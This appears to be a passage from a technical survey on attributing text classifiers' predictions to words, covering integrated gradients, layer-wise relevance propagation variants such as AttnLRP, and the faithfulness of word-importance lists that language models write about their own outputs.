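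One reason for such differences is the choice of baseline, the input that represents missing text. The blank padding used for integrated gradients was not neutral, because the classifier gave it an 11.7 percent probability of being a rigorous study. Scores measured from this baseline may exaggerate the influence of words that favour "rigorous". Every method here has the same problem, since deleting a word, masking it and starting from an empty prompt can all give different baselines.

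### A language model as the explainer

The McMaster study mainly tested whether GPT-4o could replace these methods. GPT-4o investigated the classifier by masking tokens and receiving the new probabilities. It first had to mask every token in turn. It then ran ten more rounds, testing 10 to 30 combinations of its choice in each, and finally wrote a score for every token. In one version it saw only the tokens' position numbers, and in the other it saw the tokens themselves.

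| Explainer | Faithfulness in the removal test |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 |

GPT-4o's scores were nearly useless and had close to zero correlation with the SHAP and integrated gradients scores. For example, GPT-4o scored "pilot" as evidence of rigour, while the other two methods and the human appraisal criteria treat it as evidence against it. Reversing the signs of all GPT-4o's scores made the results worse, so it had not simply confused plus and minus.

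GPT-4o seems to have failed because it had trouble keeping track of hundreds of numbers and turning them into consistent scores. It had enough information, since after the first round its prompt contained the effect of masking each token, which is all that leave-one-out needs. Sorting those numbers would have given a usable ranking. SHAP needed only 86 masked versions of a 512-token text, far fewer than GPT-4o received. Seeing the words hardly helped GPT-4o, which suggests that its knowledge of medical language couldn't replace the calculation.

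The result comes from one prompting strategy and a 2024 model that was given no worked examples. A newer model might do much better if it wrote a short program to process the measurements, but the program would then be computing the explanation. GPT-4o was also the slowest explainer and cost about a dollar per text. Integrated gradients was the fastest, taking 30 steps per text and deleting no words. Relevance propagation, which also works from inside the model, needs only one backward pass.

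## Tracing a prediction back through the layers: relevance propagation for transformers

Anyone with a model's weights can score the words in a text without deleting any. The attention layers compute a weight for every word as they run, and standard training software can compute gradients for any label in one backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also takes one backward pass, which it uses to divide the label's logit among the words.

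### Attention weights and gradients

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes averages. For each token, a head gives a weight between 0 and 1 to every token it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to average the tokens' "value" vectors:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The model computes the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ from the hidden states, and $d$ is the dimension of each query vector. The entry $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ puts on token $i$.

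A large attention weight on "bad" means that much of its value vector entered the average. It doesn't show what that vector contained, or whether later layers used it as evidence for "positive" or "negative". The weights are the same whichever label we are explaining. They also leave out the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's hidden state between attention layers.

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace words through the whole stack, but it doesn't fill those gaps. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with leave-one-out scores for BERT classifiers of film reviews. The correlation was 0.08 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and 0.04 on IMDb.

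Gradients depend on the label, but they measure how sensitive the score is to each word rather than how much each word contributed to it. Suppose "wonderful" and "superb" each add 1 to a score that the model caps at 1. With both words present, the sum is 2, so a slight change to either word leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, although the two words produced the entire score. Multiplying each gradient by its input, a common variant called gradient × input, still gives 0.

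Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, solves this problem by averaging the gradients along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each word scores 0.5 and the scores add up to 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. But the points on the path between the baseline and the text don't correspond to any real text.

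The method's results vary a lot. It matched SHAP in the McMaster study's removal test, but its correlation with leave-one-out in the BERT experiments was about zero. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that methods that are linear and whose scores add up to the output can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to a changed input. Shapley values meet both conditions too. The theorem doesn't show that such failures are common.

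### Sharing out the logit

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. LRP takes the label's logit as the total "relevance" and works back one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its output. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of all the numbers that represent it at the bottom of the network.

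A neuron whose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 has an output of 2. If its relevance is also 2, the first input receives 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the second receives −1/2 × 2 = −1, which still add up to 2. If the neuron's output had instead counted against the label in later layers, its relevance might be −4, and the shares would be −6 and 2. The second input would then count in favour of the label, because it reduced the output of a neuron that counted against it.

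Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write the rule for a linear layer as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $z_i w_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributes to neuron $j$, $z_j$ is the neuron's output and $R_j$ is its relevance. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Near-zero outputs cause trouble even so. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, a relevance of 1 would become shares of about 300 and −299. A larger $\epsilon$ shrinks such scores but loses some of the relevance.

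Constants in the network, called biases, also receive some of the relevance, so the word scores add up exactly to the logit only if all the biases are zero. Programmers can check their code by setting the biases to zero and comparing the sum with the logit. An activation function has one input and one output, so it passes its relevance back unchanged.

Relevance can be divided in more than one way while preserving the total. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes a rule for additions that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 and the relevance is 2, their shares are 1.5 and 0.5. These also add up to 2, but the second input appears to support the output that it reduced.

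### The rules that AttnLRP adds

Transformers contain operations that the linear rule doesn't fit. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (*XAI for Transformers*, 2022) blamed unreliable gradient explanations mainly on two of them, attention heads and layer normalisation. Their version of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants, which makes both steps linear. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (*AttnLRP*, 2024) kept this treatment of normalisation but also passed relevance back through the attention weights.

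Normalisation layers divide a hidden state by a measure of its size, so doubling every number in the hidden state also doubles the divisor and leaves the output the same. Gradient × input therefore assigns the hidden state almost no contribution. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss of relevance at 99 percent with common settings, which would leave hardly any for the words. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

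**Weights times values.** An attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. If we apply the linear rule to the weights while holding the values fixed, and then do the reverse, each side receives the full relevance and the total doubles. AttnLRP divides the relevance of an output $O_{jp}$ among the products that make it up, and then splits each product's share equally between the weight and the value:

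$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R_{jp}$$

If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 6 contribute 3 to the output, and that contribution has a relevance of 3, the weight and the value receive 1.5 each. This is also the Shapley value of each when a missing factor is set to zero, since the product is then zero if either one is missing.

**Softmax.** The weights' share then has to go back through the softmax function to the attention scores from which the weights came. With four tokens and all scores at zero, softmax still gives every token a weight of 0.25. No word caused that 0.25, so AttnLRP lets a hidden constant absorb part of the relevance:

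$$R(x_i) = x_i\Bigl(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is an attention score and $s_i$ is the resulting weight. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and that the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0. The first score then receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27, the second receives 0, and the constant absorbs the remaining 0.73. AttnLRP therefore doesn't preserve the total relevance at this step.

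Earlier versions of LRP required the total relevance to be preserved. In one Llama 2 example, this produced word scores as large as $10^{15}$, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. The scores exploded because an attention score of zero could receive relevance, and the next step divided by almost zero.

Relevance continues from the attention scores to the queries and keys, and so to the words that determined the attention weights. This could matter for a word like "not" if it works mainly by changing how much attention other words receive. CP-LRP can't detect that effect because it holds the attention weights fixed.

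LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which together require about as much compute as three forward passes, however long the text is. For a 300-token review, leave-one-out needs 301 forward passes, and the sampling methods for word interactions need thousands. LRP uses more memory because it has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass. Discarding some of them and recomputing them later saves memory but adds a second forward pass.

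Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP doesn't need special software for the backward pass. They mark certain quantities as constants, compute ordinary gradients and multiply them by the inputs. This gave the same scores as the original program and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

### The results of 2024

For their sentiment test, Achtibat and colleagues trained a final linear layer on top of an otherwise unchanged Llama 2 7B, which then labelled IMDb reviews with 93 percent accuracy. In 4,000 reviews, they replaced tokens with zeros, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. If the relevance ranking is faithful, the logit should fall quickly the first time and slowly the second, so the score is the area between the two logit curves.

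| Source of the word scores | Removal test on IMDb (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.64 |
| Random scores | −0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 |

Slightly more than half of the method's advantage over CP-LRP came from applying the equal split to Llama's feed-forward layers, which, like the attention layers, multiply two sets of numbers together. The rest came from the new attention rules, which raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09. The comparison doesn't include KernelSHAP, which required too much computation to run on the language models.

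The question-answering test used SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages, and measured how often the highest-scored token lay inside the correct answer. On Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP reached 96 percent and CP-LRP 50 percent. On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP reached 94 percent and CP-LRP 91 percent, while a method that combines gradients with attention rollout also reached 94 percent. Achtibat and colleagues describe this as a test of plausibility, because a model may have good reason to use words outside the answer.

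### Other models, and the order of words

These results made AttnLRP the method to beat, but its lead doesn't hold for every model. Arras and colleagues tested several methods on a grammar task, in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the subject "keys" determines the verb. They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using a dataset of 29,000 sentences and six models. Then they counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. These are the results for the larger model in each family:

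| Method | BERT-large | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.885 | 0.614 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.560 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.641 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.555 | 0.579 | 0.275 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit adds up what each layer contributes to the final hidden state and traces only the attention part back to the words. It was the best method on GPT-2 but much worse than AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Anyone with a classifier built on another model would be wise to run a removal test before choosing a method. The grammar task also assumes that the model relied on the subject, although another noun of the same grammatical number could have led it to the right verb.

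Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found, in *Revisiting LRP*, that none of the earlier versions of LRP assigned relevance to positional encodings, which transformers use to represent word order. A classifier needs word order to distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", since both contain the same words. BERT adds a vector for each position to the word's own vector, while Llama rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The new method, PA-LRP, gives each positional encoding a share of the relevance and adds that share to the score of the word at the same position.

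On a Llama 2 7B classifier fine-tuned on IMDb, PA-LRP reduced the error in one perturbation test from 7.629 to 6.521. In a second test, the error fell only from 6.548 to 6.325. The paper reports a 51 percent improvement for a smaller model, TinyLlama, but with a variant that uses only the positional share. The full method improved the same measure by 39 percent and was slightly worse than AttnLRP on another.

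The positional share alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on several measures, which suggests the earlier methods discarded useful information. But PA-LRP adds the two shares together, so a reader can't tell whether "not" mattered as a word or because of its position. It also keeps only positive contributions, so its scores can't show that a word counted against the label, and they no longer add up to the logit.

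### Disagreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues identified a different problem, which they illustrate with the function $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first, or the last two, and get the same answer. LRP's scores differ:

| Order of calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
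| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the equal split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product of the other two inputs, which is then halved between them. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. LRP's scores therefore depend partly on how a programmer arranged the calculation.

You et al. confirmed this on two small image classifiers that had identical weights and outputs but multiplied in a different order. The correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores were identical. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so the multiplications can't simply be regrouped, and it is unclear how much this flaw matters in practice.

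The researchers then applied several methods to BERT models that classify film reviews. The removal test in the table again measures the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDb | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
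| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through softmax is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers. They argue that the softmax rule uses the slope at the current attention scores, which can poorly predict what happens when a word is removed entirely.

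The conclusion assumes that leave-one-out is correct, and the removal test results are a reason to doubt that. On IMDb, both versions of LRP did about twice as well as leave-one-out in that test. Long reviews often repeat their opinion, which makes leave-one-out scores too low. Low agreement with leave-one-out can therefore reflect a weakness in leave-one-out itself. Neither version of LRP was clearly better in the removal test, since AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP on IMDb.

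Lee and Millan Arias addressed a more practical problem with the original AttnLRP software, which needs a specially modified copy of each kind of model. Their program, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and follows the record of operations that training software already keeps. That record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. For example, dividing relevance between $a$ and $b$ in the sum $a + b$ requires both values, but the software doesn't store them because the gradient is 1 for both inputs whatever their values. DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance, continues back through the network until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then fills in the result.

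The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech and image models. On SQuAD v2, the highest-scored token lay inside the model's chosen answer 97.5 percent of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 percent for Flan-T5-large. This is a fairly easy test for RoBERTa, because it scores each position as a possible start or end of the answer using the hidden state at that position. Lee and Millan Arias did not test the method on sentiment. DynamicLRP follows the operations as the programmer arranged them, so its results still depend on their order.

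### Relevance inside the model

The backward pass also gives each neuron a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to study Phi-1.5, a small language model, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One highly relevant neuron responded to sentences about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote instead that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The researchers used the relevance scores to locate the neurons, but had to collect sentences that activated them to work out what they represented.

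Arora and colleagues instead learn by experiment how important each internal part of the model is. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, gives each part a score. It repeatedly picks a random number $k$, leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scored parts alone, and moves the others towards the values they take on a contrasting input. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer for as many values of $k$ as possible.

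They tested it on four open models with up to eight billion parameters, using arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and sentences where the model must work out who receives something. It scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the next best entry. It significantly outperformed AttnLRP and the other methods they tried, although AttnLRP's rankings were among the most similar to its own. But the learned scores describe which parts matter across a whole dataset, so they don't replace a map of the words in one review. Learning them can also take thousands of training steps, while AttnLRP needs one backward pass.

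### Reading a relevance map of a review

A relevance map shows which words in a single review raised or lowered the label's logit. It might show that a classifier relied on an actor's name or on "10/10" instead of the reviewer's argument. For a prompted classifier, the calculation starts from the logit of the word "positive" in the answer, and the map covers the instruction as well as the review. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, some of the relevance will go to the words of that reasoning, because they have become part of the input.

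The map doesn't show how the model combined the words. Imagine two simple classifiers for "The film is not bad". The first adds 1 to the logit for "positive" if "not" is present and another 1 if "bad" is present. The second adds 2 only if both words are present. It does this by doubling the product of two numbers, each of which is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. Both classifiers give the review a logit of 2, and in both, LRP gives "not" and "bad" a relevance of 1 each. The identical maps correctly show that both words counted, but only the second classifier has learned anything like negation. Without "not", the review gets a logit of 1 from the first classifier and 0 from the second.

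## Word-importance lists written by the model itself

Relevance propagation requires access to a model's weights, and deletion methods require running the model many times. A simpler option with a prompted classifier is to ask the model, in the same prompt, for a label and a list of the words that mattered. Such a list is a self-explanation, an explanation that a model writes about its own output. This method works on closed models and takes little more computation than asking for the label alone.

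The scores in such a list look like the attributions in the last two sections, but the model generates them by predicting the next token, as it does with all its text. When it writes "superb: 0.9", the prediction can draw on the hidden states behind the label, so the 0.9 could reflect what produced the label. It could also reflect how people usually talk about the word "superb" in the model's training data.

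### ChatGPT scores 100 sentences

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that much of the later work responds to. They gave ChatGPT 100 random film-review sentences from SST and asked it to score every word and punctuation mark from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), to three decimal places. They also asked for a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else.

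One version of the prompt asked for the scores before the label, and another reversed the order. The scores can't influence a label that comes before them, but when they come first, the model computes the label from text that includes them, so they may help cause the decision they are supposed to explain. Two other prompts asked only for the most important words, about a fifth of the sentence, because people don't normally explain their decisions with numerical scores.

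Asking ChatGPT for an explanation seemed to make it less accurate. It labelled 92 percent of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88 percent when it scored the words afterwards, and 85 percent when it scored them first. With the short word lists, accuracy was 83 percent when the list came after the label and 80 percent when it came before. ChatGPT scored the words after choosing the label in the 88 percent case, so the drop from 92 must come from the different prompt or from chance, since four points are only four sentences. A user who adds "explain your answer" to a prompt may get an explanation of a slightly different classifier. Huang and colleagues allowed for this by running occlusion and LIME with the same prompts that produced the self-explanations.

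They then applied the removal tests, in which higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency, scores first | Comprehensiveness, label first | Sufficiency, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

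ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's and took far less time. LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies of each sentence, which took about 20 minutes, while ChatGPT wrote its scores in the same reply as the label. But the comparison doesn't include a random ranking of the words, so it doesn't show how much of each result would come from deleting words at random.

The methods also disagreed strongly about which words mattered, even though their rankings did equally well in the test. This could mean that the test can't separate good rankings from bad ones, or that each ranking found part of the truth. The details of the experiment support the first explanation.

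### How rounded answers weakened the tests

ChatGPT's interface didn't provide token probabilities, so Huang and colleagues used the confidence scores that ChatGPT wrote in its responses. These were nearly always round numbers such as 0.7 or 0.9, and they often stayed the same when a word was removed. In one case, the researchers deleted words one after another from "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." The confidence started at 0.9, stayed there without "ever", and fell to 0.8 without "greatest". It was still 0.8 when only "One of the, movies." remained. Deleting "One" as well lowered it to 0.5, so by this measure "One" mattered three times as much as "greatest".

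A word's occlusion score is 0 when hiding the word leaves ChatGPT's confidence unchanged. This was the score for 82.6 percent of the words when ChatGPT wrote the scores first and for 54.5 percent when it wrote the label first. The researchers had to order these tied words at random.

One of their tests checked whether a ranking matched the effects of deleting each word alone. Occlusion scores are those effects, so occlusion should have had a correlation of 1. It had 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other, so this test can't identify a faithful explanation. The tests that delete many words at once were less affected by ties, but they used the same rounded confidences.

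The word scores were also coarse. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.7 different values per sentence when it scored the words before giving the label, and 5.7 when it scored them after. Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by putting worked examples in the prompt, including one in which "great" had a score of 0.825. ChatGPT then gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a new sentence, and also copied the example's score for "the". A copied score can't measure how much a word affected the new sentence's label, and Huang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was learning to mimic explanations supplied by people.

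### A check that needs no confidence scores

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided the rounding problem by using only labels. Their check works as follows for a film review:

1. Ask the model for the sentiment, and let it answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown".
2. In a new session, ask it to list the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
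3. Replace every listed word with a marker that reads "redacted".
4. In another new session, ask for the sentiment again, with the same prompt as before.

The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review. The separate sessions matter because a model that sees its earlier answers might follow them. The researchers also tested two other kinds of self-explanation. In a *redaction*, the model blanks out the important words itself, and the check is the same. In a *counterfactual*, the model edits the review to reverse its sentiment, and the edit counts as faithful if the model's label reverses too.

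They applied the check to five open models, using IMDb reviews and three sets of reading tasks. On sentiment, the most faithful kind of explanation was counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B, and redactions for Falcon 40B. Mistral's word lists did far better on IMDb than those of any other model, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 2's lists passed on two of the reading tasks, in one of which the answer depends on only two words, a person and a place. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the largest Llama 2, so its failures on IMDb probably don't come from the wording of one prompt.

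The three kinds of explanation are harder to compare than the models, because each kind is judged by a different standard. A word list passes only if it contains nearly every word from which the model could infer the sentiment. Long reviews repeat their verdict, so a list of three words that did matter will fail if a fourth remains in the text. A counterfactual only has to flip the label, and the model can add new words to do it. Llama 2's better results with counterfactuals may therefore reflect differences in the checks as much as in the explanations. The contrast between Mistral's lists and Llama 2's is more reliable, since both were tested with the same check on the same dataset. Even so, faithful lists from one model don't show that a new model's lists will be faithful.

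### Lists that resemble human judgement

A model might write a good list without access to its own workings, by naming the words a person would name. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Gemma models. The researchers asked the models to classify 200 titles of food recalls by hazard and 200 excerpts from film reviews by sentiment, and then to name the phrases that had most influenced them. They compared these phrases with the ones human annotators had marked, and with scores based on gradients and attention.

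For the food titles, the models' phrases tended to match both the human annotations and the gradient × input scores. A title usually contains only one or two decisive words, such as "salmonella", which any method is likely to find. For the film reviews, the phrases overlapped with the human annotations to varying degrees but did not correlate with the gradient or attention scores. The phrases could still be faithful, since gradient × input did poorly in the removal tests on Llama 2 in the last section.

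When Randl and colleagues masked words, the phrases marked by people also did well in the removal tests, although the annotators knew nothing about these models. The researchers argue that the models' phrases pass such tests because these phrases mimic human assessment. This is plausible for ordinary reviews, where people and classifiers both rely on words like "superb". A list copied from human habits would fail only when the classifier relied on something people would ignore, such as the length of the review, and few test sets contain many such cases.

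Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, measured the resemblance in three languages. They used SST sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and annotators marked the words that supported the correct label. The revised study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Its measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

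$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the two agree, because both mark the word or both leave it unmarked, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each mark 4 words in a 20-word sentence. If 3 of their words match, they agree on 18 of the 20, and $\kappa$ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If only 2 match, $\kappa$ is 0.38.

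On the sentiment sentences, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which in this example would mean agreeing on between two and three of the four words. It was lower for Mistral in Danish (0.32) and Italian (0.31) and for Gemma in Danish (0.33), although the models classified the sentences well in all three cases. Agreement was lower on harder material, with kappa ranging from 0.12 to 0.48 on long news articles about forced labour and from 0.12 to 0.24 on evidence for and against claims about climate change. The three human annotators didn't agree closely on the climate evidence either, with an average kappa of 0.36 with one another.

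These figures describe plausibility. Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness by masking words and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell relative to the alternative. Over the first 5 to 10 percent of tokens masked, starting with the model's chosen words caused a steeper drop than starting with those that relevance propagation ranked highest. The two methods weren't tested on equal terms, however. The models had named words without ranking them, so the researchers ordered those words by testing which ones lowered the probability most. For relevance propagation, they used the method's own ranking, which often gave high scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the text. When the researchers masked the model's chosen words in random order, the early drop was much less pronounced.

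In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024), Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues instead changed the classifier to see whether its explanations would change too. They fine-tuned three open models on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, and compared the models' explanations with human annotations before and after. They scored the match with F1, which balances the share of the model's chosen words that people had marked against the share of the human-marked words that the model chose.

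| Llama 3 8B on sentence pairs | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word list written by the model | 43.1 | 30.0 |
| Gradient × input | 44.6 | 49.2 |

Fine-tuning made the model a much better classifier. As accuracy rose, the gradient scores moved closer to the human annotations, as one would expect if the model had learned to use the right words, but the written lists moved further away. This suggests that the model writes its list by a process largely separate from the one that picks the label. Alternatively, training a model only to output labels may damage its ability to follow other instructions, including a request for a list. Fayyaz and colleagues also masked the cited words and concluded that attention and gradient methods were more faithful than the written lists.

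Fayyaz and colleagues also found a problem with earlier masking tests. Before fine-tuning, the open models did little better than chance on two of the three tasks, and they could give almost every text the same label. Masking can then hardly change the label, so every explanation looks unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues had excluded all misclassified texts, which Fayyaz and colleagues point out can make up more than half of a dataset.

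### Training a model to name the right words

If models don't write faithful lists on their own, perhaps they can learn to. The obstacle is that nobody can supply the correct answers, since human annotations show only what people find important. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, got their training answers from the model's own behaviour:

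1. Record the model's label for a text and the probability of that label.
2. Replace each word in turn with a redaction marker, and find the word whose loss lowers the probability most. This is the top word by leave-one-out.
3. Create a training example in which the model gives its label and then, when asked for the most important word, names that word.
4. Train the model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 from its original instruction training so that it keeps its other abilities.

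The models were Tulu 2 7B and 13B, two instruction-following versions of Llama 2. The tasks were labelling the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News). The table shows how often a model's label changed when the single word it had named was redacted.

| Model and training | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AG News |
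|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no extra training | 0.120 | 0.199 | 0.248 |
| 7B, trained on correct labels | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| 7B, trained on influential words | 0.300 | 0.457 | 0.199 |
| 13B, no extra training | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| 13B, trained on correct labels | 0.141 | 0.182 | 0.099 |
| 13B, trained on influential words | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.281 |

A success rate of 30 percent on tweets is close to the best possible. With only two labels, the word that lowers the label's probability most will flip the label if any single word can. In a sample of the training tweets, those words flipped the label 34 percent of the time for the 7B model and 30 percent for the 13B model, so most tweets have no single word that can flip the label. Training on correct labels barely helped, so the gain on tweets came from learning about influential words rather than from becoming a better classifier.

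Some of this ability carried over to new situations. With no limit on list length, the share of tweets whose label changed rose after training from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model. Longer lists flip more labels, so Doi and colleagues also compared lists of equal length, from one word to five, and the trained models were consistently better. The 13B model trained on tweets improved by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AG News, which it hadn't seen in this training. It also got better at redacting texts and at editing them to reverse the label. Its successful lists included words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Oracle" for news, so it hadn't just memorised emotional words.

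The AG News results need more caution because training on influential words reduced accuracy there, from 75.0 to 53.2 percent for the 7B model and from 81.5 to 59.7 percent for the 13B model, although the paper describes the changes in accuracy as not significant. A less certain classifier may change its label more easily when a word is removed, so part of the 13B model's gain on AG News could come from worse classification. This concern doesn't apply to tweets, where accuracy rose for both models.

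The trained model has learned to predict the result of a deletion, much as PLEX does with a separate network, and its lists have the same weaknesses as leave-one-out. Because the training and the test both use redaction, the gains don't show that the lists would do better on another kind of test.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, give a reason to take that concern seriously. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on multiple-choice questions, using explanations written in sentences instead of word lists. For each question, they scored how much every input word contributed to the model's answer and to each of five explanations. They then trained the model to favour the explanation whose word ranking best matched the answer's over the one whose ranking matched it worst.

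Before training, the match was weak. With LIME scores, the 8B model's average rank correlation on one set of commonsense questions was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. Training improved the match without reducing accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other sets of questions. However, training with LIME scores did not improve the match measured with integrated gradients, or the reverse. The measure also compares what influenced the two texts, not what the explanation states, so an explanation could depend heavily on the word "not" and never mention it.

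Even without special training, a model can write a useful list if people treat it as a guess to check. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as two listings of one camera. Across three models and ten datasets, the models' own importance scores were often unstable and only weakly reflected what drove their answers. Asked how they had arrived at the scores, different models gave largely inconsistent accounts. Methods that alter the records and observe the result were much more reliable but needed too many calls to the model. The researchers' own method, Ellmer, collects the top items from lists the model writes under three different prompts and uses them to guide its search for changes that flip the answer. Its explanations were about as good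 as those of the slower methods, while using as little as a tenth of the computing resources.

### The case against removal tests

All these results come from tests that remove or alter words. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, that such tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves.

Part of their case is that labels and explanations vary between runs, so comparing one run before a deletion with one after it proves little. Repeating each run would show how much of a change is random. Models also react to edits that should make no difference, such as a missing comma, so a deletion may change the label just by damaging the sentence. Deleting the same number of random words would provide a useful comparison, because that damages the sentence too. Both objections are therefore reasons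 to control removal tests better, and neither rules them out in principle.

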